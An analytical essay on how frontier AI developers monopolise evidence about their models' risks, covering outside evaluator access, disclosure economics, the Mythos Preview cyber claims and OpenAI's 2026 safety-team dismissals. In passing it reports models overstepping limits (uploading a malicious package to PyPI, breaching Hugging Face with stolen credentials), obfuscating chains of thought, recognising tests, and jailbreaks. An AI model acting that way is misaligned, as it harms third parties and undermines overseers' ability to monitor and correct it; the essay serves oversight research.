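# The epistemic monopoly on frontier AI risk, and ways to widen who can assess it

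## What outsiders can and cannot observe about a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Governments and researchers want to know what these models could do if misused, for instance in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon, and how they behave with little supervision. The companies hold much of the evidence on both questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, points out that developers know what data they used for training, which safety problems arose during development and how the models performed in internal tests. The companies do not disclose much of this information.

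### From training run to release

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds the weights can run, alter and inspect it. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the data to the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. In post-training, they train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Many recent models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Developers often hide this text from users or show them only a summary.

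During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular points in the process. An outside tester who gets access before release usually tests one of these, and it may differ from the version the company later releases. The company then builds the model into a larger system with input and output filters, web access and other tools. ChatGPT is such a system, and GPT-5 was one of the models behind it. So a member of the public who uses a chatbot is testing the model and its filters together, and can't easily separate their effects.

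Developers often use a model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, before any public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that such a model may reach the public later or never. Anthropic wrote that its staff had "widely used" its Mythos model during the later stages of development, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Companies deploy models internally partly because they can give an in-house model access to data and infrastructure that they would never open to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that several developers are trying to use internal models to automate AI research, and cites OpenAI's internal goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026.

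The public version can therefore be a poor guide to what a company has. Bengio and colleagues state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. These are expectations from a small sample. One participant described how the gap could become routine if a company trains a strong model, keeps it internal, and sells cheaper models trained on its outputs.

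### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do or enable serious harm. A tester might have the model try to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer network and record how far it gets, or give it laboratory problems that normally require a trained virologist.

A high score is fairly good evidence that the ability exists, although testers can overestimate it. A low score is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, an instruction from the developer may have blocked the answer, or the tester may have asked badly. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability, through better prompting, tools, or further training, so that the test does not understate it. This takes time, and testers who have little of it can mostly establish only what is obvious. *Expanding External Access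 to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build the software that a model needs for long tasks, or repeat runs that failed.

Outsiders' access to a model limits what they can observe as much as their time does. Most use an API, which accepts inputs and returns outputs while the weights stay on the company's servers. Structured access is a controlled arrangement that gives them more access than this, still without handing over the weights. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* found, through a literature analysis and interviews, that access to relevant models frequently limited research and that the access researchers needed varied a great deal with their subject.

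### Four layers of evidence

It helps to sort the evidence by how far inside the company it lies.

| Layer of evidence | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|
| The public model's answers | Anyone with an account or API access |
| Versions without safeguards, with full chains of thought | Staff, and outside testers whom the company selects |
| Training data, training records and unreleased models | Staff; outsiders mostly see what the company publishes |
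| Usage logs, incidents and staff judgement | Staff, and in part regulators or affected third parties |

The public model's answers are more informative than their position in the table suggests. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite the discovery that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's safety training, which requires only ordinary use to find. But ordinary use cannot establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities, because filters and refusals hide what it could do without them. Usage limits can also keep a tester from running enough trials for a reliable result. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) objects that companies do not release evaluations that others could reproduce, so public users cannot check the company's own safety tests either.

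Testing versions without safeguards removes some of that uncertainty. A "helpful-only" model has not been trained to refuse, so a wrong answer from it more likely reflects real inability, and its full chain of thought can help show whether it was holding back. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat the safeguards across many requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. Testing conditions are often worse than this. Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days where they used to get weeks, and researchers often share one connection to the model and quickly hit its usage cap. A model's answers are also less informative once it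 can recognise a test and adapt to it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this as one reason to let evaluators examine a model's internals.

Training records can settle some questions that can't be settled by talking to the finished model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* gives an example. During reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function scores the model's outputs. Through a technical error, Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to that program while training Mythos, and the same error affected two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. Training that rewards or penalises the reasoning text can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the text less useful for understanding what the model is doing. *The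 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites OpenAI research suggesting that models might learn to obfuscate their intentions under this kind of pressure. Someone who only queried the three released models would have had little chance of detecting the error. Redwood Research, an outside safety group, could criticise Anthropic's processes because Anthropic had disclosed the error.

Incidents inside a company leave evidence that takes judgement to interpret. In one case that Anthropic published, its Claude Mythos 5 model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's interpretation was that the model tended to disregard or misinterpret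 such evidence, and acted recklessly in pursuit of a narrow task. An outsider who found the package on PyPI would have known that something had gone wrong, but could not have told whether that interpretation or a simpler one, such as an honest mistake, was correct. Some incidents do reach outsiders directly. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models, during safety testing, had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

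Staff judgement is even harder to share with outsiders. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, judging from their own experience, found that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average, but readers can't re-measure that figure.

Researchers disagree about whether plenty of access to one layer can make up for a lack of access to another. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, a study of lawsuits over automated systems, that kinds of access are largely exchangeable. A litigant without the model's internals may get equivalent information from user logs, enough queries and enough computing power. Charnock and colleagues, writing about safety tests, hold that kinds of access "do not appear to be substitutable", since a hidden backdoor may escape a tester who can only query the model, even one who has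 the whole training dataset. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different tasks. A litigant usually has to show that a particular harm happened, which can be done in several ways. A safety evaluator often has to give grounds for thinking that a dangerous ability or tendency is absent, and each layer the evaluator cannot access leaves a gap in the evidence.

### What makes an epistemic monopoly

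A party has an epistemic monopoly on a question when it alone has the evidence, skill and permission needed to reach and state a well-founded judgement on it. The phrase is a descriptive label, not a settled technical term. A developer can have a monopoly on some questions about its model but not others. For example, anyone can test whether a public chatbot will explain how to pick a lock, but by default only its developer can establish whether a training error has made its reasoning text unreliable.

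Koppl (2011), in *How to Cope With Monopoly Forensic Science*, described American crime laboratories as having a similar "two-fold monopoly", in testing and in interpretation. The monopoly in testing means that one side's evidence can be left out of the record, because nobody else decides which tests to run or which results to report. The monopoly in interpretation causes harm when results are ambiguous, because analysts then have to rely on their prior expectations and on which errors they most want to avoid. Koppl stresses that this happens even when analysts are conscientious and free of cognitive bias. His later book, *Expert Failure*, traces many expert monopolies to licensing rules and protected government posts, and recommends letting rival experts in. That remedy would not be enough by itself for frontier AI, because rival experts would still have no checkpoint to test.

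Outsiders need the means to use their skills as well as the skills themselves. Cen and colleagues list seven things that the party in control of an AI system tends to have and its challengers tend to lack: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The last three would remain scarce even if a court ordered the release of every file. According to a 2026 Fortune article supporting a US bill on independent verification, most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies. This is an advocate's estimate, not a headcount, but it is consistent with the cost of the work.

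People most easily overlook the need for permission to publish. OpenAI says that it supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work "following confidentiality and accuracy review". An assessor who has seen and understood the evidence may therefore still need the company's agreement to publish the details. How much the company removes in such a review depends on the contract and on its own restraint.

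None of this requires bad faith. In *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Keith Harris uses "epistemic domination" for a relation in which one party can control another's evidence but the other cannot control theirs. Harris counts the capacity as enough, even if no one exercises it, and gives parents and teachers as benign cases. Bad faith is a separate and reasonable worry. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to argue that AI firms may have incentives to conceal or distort what they know about risk.

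Several companies compete in frontier AI, but each can still hold an epistemic monopoly over its own models, because even a rival with all the necessary skill lacks the logs and training records. Competition can make the secrecy worse. Cen and colleagues quote Meta as saying it withheld Llama 2's training data mix "for competitive reasons".

Ordinary trade secrecy is a closer comparison, but it covers less, because independent laboratories can still test what a manufacturer sells even if the recipe is secret. Secrecy becomes a problem when it also prevents testing. Cen and colleagues illustrate this with TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a DNA sample matches a suspect. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. In one refusal, the court relied on published studies and expert testimony that came largely from the program's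 developer, who had a financial interest in it. A New Jersey court ruled the other way, noting that the developer had written six of the seven studies presented. That court also had the example of FST, a similar program whose code a judge had earlier ordered released. An audit had found that FST overstated the likelihood of guilt because of a design choice that could not be seen in the description of the method. Cen and colleagues call this pattern the "privatization of proof", in which challengers must justify their request for access with evidence that only access would give them. These programs were much simpler than a frontier model, so the cases show how the mechanism works but are weak evidence of how common it is in frontier AI.

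A shortage of experts is a different problem. More training and better pay would ease it in time, but they would not help a qualified researcher whom the company has not given access.

### Two test cases

No one has an epistemic monopoly on what an openly downloadable model can do. Anyone may run it, remove its safeguards by further training, read its full chain of thought and study its internals, normally without asking the developer before publishing the results. Only a few groups have the skill and computing power for the most demanding tests, but no single party can shut the others out. Some evidence is still closed. Meta let people download Llama 2 but did not disclose its data mix, and independent researchers cannot afford to repeat the training of a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Once people run copies on their own machines, nobody has a full set of usage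 logs, including the developer.

When a model is unreleased, outsiders cannot examine any of the three parts unless the company lets them. They may not know that the model exists, which makes it hard to ask for access. The people who have learned its quirks are employees, whose confidentiality duties limit what they may say. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what information about internal deployments the summaries should contain.

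The public may get a risk report, in which the developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview assesses, among other dangers, whether the model might poison the training data of future models or keep a rogue copy of itself running inside the company. Readers can check whether the report's reasoning is consistent, but they would need the training records and internal logs to check whether its claims are true.

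## What follows when only the developer can judge the danger

People who cannot check a company's risk report still have to decide how much of it to believe. A customer may have to decide whether to rely on the model, and a legislator whether to regulate it. The concern about epistemic monopoly rests on an argument about people in this position:

1. Only people inside the company have the evidence that would settle how dangerous its model is.
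2. The company gains when others read that evidence as reassuring.
3. Outsiders cannot check the company's reading.
4. Outsiders therefore have reason to discount what the company says, even when it is true, and governments write rules without the facts that those rules depend on.

A company that tested thoroughly and found little risk can publish the same statement as a company that barely looked. If readers can't tell them apart, the thorough company gets no credit for its extra work, and people can dismiss a justified warning as easily as an exaggerated one. The argument mostly holds, but its claim about reassurance is too simple, and its claim about evidence applies much more to some dangers than to others.

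### What only insiders know

Outsiders with access to a model can measure some of its abilities fairly well. For example, a government laboratory can test whether it can take over a test network. Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether a model is speeding up AI research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to find and fix safety problems.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Its automated research tasks no longer helped, because the model passed the thresholds for top human performance on them. Its index of model capabilities had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period before Mythos Preview as it had earlier, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Anthropic attributed the faster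 rise to human research. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people who had made the advances, but it called this the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

Anthropic also concluded that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers. Its Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement, drawing on conversations with employees and observation of their work, and the company acknowledged that the basis for it was hard to set out clearly. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected, perhaps rightly, that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents, but readers can't question the respondents themselves.

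Anthropic did share some more detailed evidence with external reviewers. Even so, it was less confident in its conclusion about research acceleration than it had been for any earlier model, and its public and private estimates of that acceleration have differed. A legislator who wanted to limit AI-driven research would need this evidence to decide where to set the limit.

### Companies that warn about their own products

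One reply is that companies have not been especially reassuring. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In the model's system card, it called the world's rapid progress towards superhuman systems alarming. In a separate risk update, it disclosed errors it had found in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic would not have published any of this if it cared only about calming people down.

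But a warning can also be good for business. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, who described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Customers and investors who hear that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable. A developer would lose more by admitting that it cannot control the model or should not be using it internally. Anthropic's risk update was still reassuring on that question, putting the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

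A developer has a stake in how others read its evidence, but it may benefit from alarm on one question and calm on another. This is worse for outsiders than a constant bias towards reassurance, because they could correct for a constant bias.

Ding's paper also gives a reason to expect silence from laboratories that sincerely want to prevent accidents. In the model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a hazard. A public warning helps defenders, which the laboratory values at *b*, but takes resources worth *k* to prepare. The warning may also lead a rival to infer that the laboratory is ahead and to speed up its own research. If the rival does so with probability *x* and the laboratory then loses *K*, the laboratory warns only when *k* is less than *b* − *Kx*. Suppose that *b* is 10 and *x* is one half. A laboratory that would lose 4 warns whenever *k* is less than 8, while one that would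 lose 12 warns only when *k* is less than 4. The laboratories with the most valuable leads therefore stay silent most often, and their warnings plausibly matter most.

Paying laboratories to report would not be a simple fix for this. Over a wide range of cases in Ding's model, a larger reward produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. Someone who looked only at the published warnings would miss the second effect, because the mix of leading and trailing laboratories issuing them would not change. The model is more encouraging about laboratories that gain nothing from a warning except a lower risk of a shared accident. If such a laboratory chooses to warn, the warning reduces that risk overall, even after the rival responds. These results are theoretical, and Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed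 OpenAI's release schedule.

### Secrecy as protection

Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold some evidence, because attackers can also read what is published. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argued in the company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that publishing details of those flaws would be irresponsible. This seems clearly correct, since criminals can use a working browser attack until users install the fix.

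But the argument justifies much less secrecy than companies practice. An attacker learns little from a model's false-alarm rate or the number of failed attempts behind each success. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie (2026), calls for aggregate figures like these, independent audits, and funded access for academic researchers. Publishing the figures carries very little risk of misuse, though wider access carries some.

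Secrecy about flaws also protects people less as AI improves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, argues that once AI makes searching for flaws nearly effortless, attackers will find them with or without disclosure. Defenders' only remaining advantage is then using the newest model while attackers are a generation behind. This is a decent argument for giving defenders early access to a model like Mythos, but a poor one for hiding how well the model performs.

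### Liability, reputation and the meaning of silence

Another reply is that a company that misleads the public will eventually be held liable in court or lose business. The legal part of this reply is weak when the evidence stays inside the company, because a claimant has to show what the company knew and so runs into the "privatization of proof" that Cen and colleagues describe.

Economists also disagree about whether higher damages lead firms to disclose more. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a 2017 result by Ronald Dye in which higher damages for non-disclosure lead firms to disclose less. The paper's own model predicts that higher damages can make a firm switch sooner from selective to full disclosure. Dye's model assumes that courts eventually see exactly what the manager withheld. That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI, because the relevant fact may be in a training log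 that nobody outside the developer knows to ask for.

Reputation has a better theoretical case. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in the same year, showed that buyers who are suspicious of silence can make sellers disclose what they know. Suppose that every firm can prove how risky its product is, at no cost, and that risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If all firms were silent, buyers would assume the average risk, 0.5, so every firm below 0.5 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then assume a risk of 0.75 for the firms still silent, and those below 0.75 would publish too. This continues until only the riskiest firm has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for frontier AI, nobody would need to compel disclosure, because outsiders could treat silence as an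 admission of high risk.

Unravelling depends on conditions that frontier AI often fails to meet. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that anti-fraud law has to be strong enough to keep published statements truthful. Outsiders also have to be able to verify the evidence, and they cannot verify the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement. Finally, disclosure has to do the firm little harm. If publishing harms a firm as much as an extra 0.1 of perceived risk would, firms in the example above with a risk over 0.8 stay silent. For a frontier developer, the harm might come from revealing research secrets that a rival could use. Such harm does not always prevent unravelling, however. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive when extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because buyers then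 judge silence so harshly that firms would rather disclose.

The most important condition here is that outsiders know the firm has the evidence. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) studies why managers withhold facts that would affect their firm's share price but not help its competitors. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises that work as showing that when outsiders are unsure whether a firm is informed, they cannot tell whether a silent firm is withholding information or has none. A firm with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

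### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real model's risk. Each firm has a risk between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and wants outsiders to think its risk is low. With probability *q*, a firm has no verifiable evidence and can only stay silent. Otherwise, it can prove its risk or stay silent, at no cost. Outsiders know *q* but not which silent firms have evidence.

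Firms with evidence will publish if their risk is below some threshold *t*. A firm exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so *t* must equal the average risk that outsiders assign to a silent firm. The silent firms are a mixture. Those without evidence are a share *q* of all firms, with an average risk of 1/2. Those hiding bad results are a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*), with an average risk of (1 + *t*)/2. Averaging over both gives

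*t* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)]

Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves *q*(2*t* − 1) = (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)². Since 2*t* − 1 is the same as *t*² − (1 − *t*)², this reduces to *qt*² = (1 − *t*)². Taking positive square roots gives √*q* × *t* = 1 − *t*, so

*t* = 1/(1 + √*q*)

A more general equation in the paper by Bertomeu and colleagues gives the same threshold when disclosure costs nothing. The share of all firms that stay silent is √*q*, and the share of silent firms that are hiding something is 1 − √*q*.

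| Chance that a firm has no evidence (*q*) | Firms with evidence stay silent above a risk of | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 10% | 90% |

Even a small doubt about whether a firm has evidence lets it hide a lot of bad news. When only one firm in ten lacks evidence, a firm with a risk of 0.95 can stay silent and outsiders will put its risk at 0.76. Outsiders also come to discount a firm's true statement that it has no evidence. Such a firm has an average risk of 0.5, but outsiders put it at 0.76 too, because the firm can't prove that it isn't withholding evidence.

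Real developers have more room to be selective than this, because they run many tests and can choose which results to publish. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds a common theme in the research on such cases: unravelling fails when outsiders are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove it has no more. If a developer publishes ten reassuring results, outsiders may not know whether it ran ten tests or forty.

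Proof that a company ran a test can therefore matter as much as the result, because it changes what outsiders can infer if the company publishes nothing. In the example, such proof reduces *q* to zero and raises the threshold to 1, so every firm except the very riskiest gains by publishing, even without a law requiring it to.

The proof has to show both that a test was run and that it was a good one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes produce inconclusive results. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers can't tell the bad ones from the inconclusive ones. Dangerous capability evaluations are especially vulnerable to this problem, because a developer can often say that a worrying score came from a flawed test, or that a low score needs more elicitation. A useful record would therefore include which checkpoint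 the testers used, how long they had and what counted as success, all fixed before anyone knew the score.

A law that requires companies to publish test results, but does not require them to test, could discourage testing. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) reports a 1985 finding by Matthews and Postlewaite about a seller who has not yet decided whether to take a test. The seller takes the test and reveals the result if disclosure is voluntary, but does not take it if disclosure is mandatory. Under a mandatory rule, outsiders know that a seller who discloses nothing has no result, so they have no reason to suspect a bad one. Frontier developers have other reasons to test their models, but the finding suggests requiring tests as well as publication.

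A developer can sometimes prove that a document exists without publishing it. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of vulnerability reports that they could not yet release. A hash is a short code computed from a document. In practice, nobody can recover the document from the hash, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of these hashes, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026, and withdrawn entries stay visible. The ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it does not show how many searches found nothing. Its dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hashes themselves. It also covers flaws in other people's software, and a similar ledger for safety tests of the company's own models would bear more directly on the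 monopoly.

### What outsiders could establish about Mythos Preview

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of its behaviour. The company told the public about the model's abilities six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. It would instead give access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, so the company was free to decide whether to limit access and which partners to choose. Anthropic has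 since widened access, but it still provides the latest Mythos model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to organisations it has vetted.

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. They also reported thousands of further high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. They based this severity claim on a sample of 198 reports, in which outside contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. They acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

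Many readers discounted the claims, much as the argument predicts. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch and pointed to the 198 manual reviews. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who did not doubt some of the results but suspected hype, because outsiders could not evaluate the model or see what role humans had played. Schneier thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Even Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that had presented the model as alarming, put the chance of overstatement at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

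Some independent evidence did exist, because the British government had access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the government's AI Security Institute, reported that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

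In June, the research group Epoch AI tried to settle the dispute from public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack), two abilities that the public argument had often mixed together.

The answer was fairly clear for exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. This supports the restriction itself. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that exploit development was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. But the index is not wholly independent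 of Anthropic. One of the benchmarks that contributed most to the jump was the company's own, and Epoch AI took the model's perfect score on it from a remark in a post.

The review also explained why some observers had seen no large jump. Two versions of the model were in circulation, and people on each side of the argument were right about the one they had in mind. Some testers had used an early checkpoint that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. For example, the AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems, but the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

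Epoch AI could not establish how much better the model was than earlier ones at finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The partners' favourable reports don't settle the question, because Anthropic had given the partners free credits and Epoch AI did not treat them as neutral.

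There was also some evidence against a large jump. The security company AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several AI scanners on the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better. Epoch AI's best guess was that the main practical gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, since a model that can build an exploit can use it to check whether a flaw is real.

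No public benchmark could settle the question, because models already scored close to the maximum on those that measured discovery. The closest alternative was a closed Anthropic test that rewarded exploitation as well as discovery. In that test, Mythos Preview crashed the target program 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the later Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has since published some of the figures Schneier asked for. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That rate may not hold for the other five-sixths, because Anthropic's process gives priority to severe findings. The count also combines results from all Claude models, so it cannot show how many flaws an older model would have found for the same money.

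## Employees as the public's source, and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

When a developer's employee speaks in public, outsiders can learn something the company did not choose to tell them. How often this happens depends on what employees' contracts allow and what happens to those who speak.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. Companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. That left current and former employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising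 concerns with anyone except the companies. Whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

Thirteen current and former employees signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

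The complaint about contracts came a few weeks after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, had refused and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the first reports.

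The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding pay or shares that an employee has already earned.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. They would support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
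4. They would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

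The technology newsletter Platformer was sympathetic but asked, in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, why the signatories had given so few details. The complaint was fair, and a warning without details was easy to ignore, but anyone who gave details might have broken the kind of agreement that the letter objected to.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, using stolen credentials to get information for a task. OpenAI then brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

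Two OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. OpenAI dismissed both in the week of 28 September, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of what each side said next.

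On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The Journal's sources said that the three had allegedly passed confidential company information to a third-party AI safety organisation, as relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say who had received the information.

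The researchers answered on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honour its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing auditors' access.

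Each also described the dismissal separately. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never removed it, although she had asked it to when she no longer needed the access. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

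Only Korbak reported being told that METR was the reason for the dismissal, and the accusation Wang described had nothing to do with METR. The evidence therefore does not fully support the common summary that OpenAI fired three people for giving secrets to METR.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports the company's statement that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

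OpenAI had invited METR in, and METR's report had been public for about a month when the dismissals happened. METR kept working with the company, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is some evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work. It is weak evidence about why Korbak lost his job, since a company can want an outside evaluator and still want its staff to tell that evaluator less.

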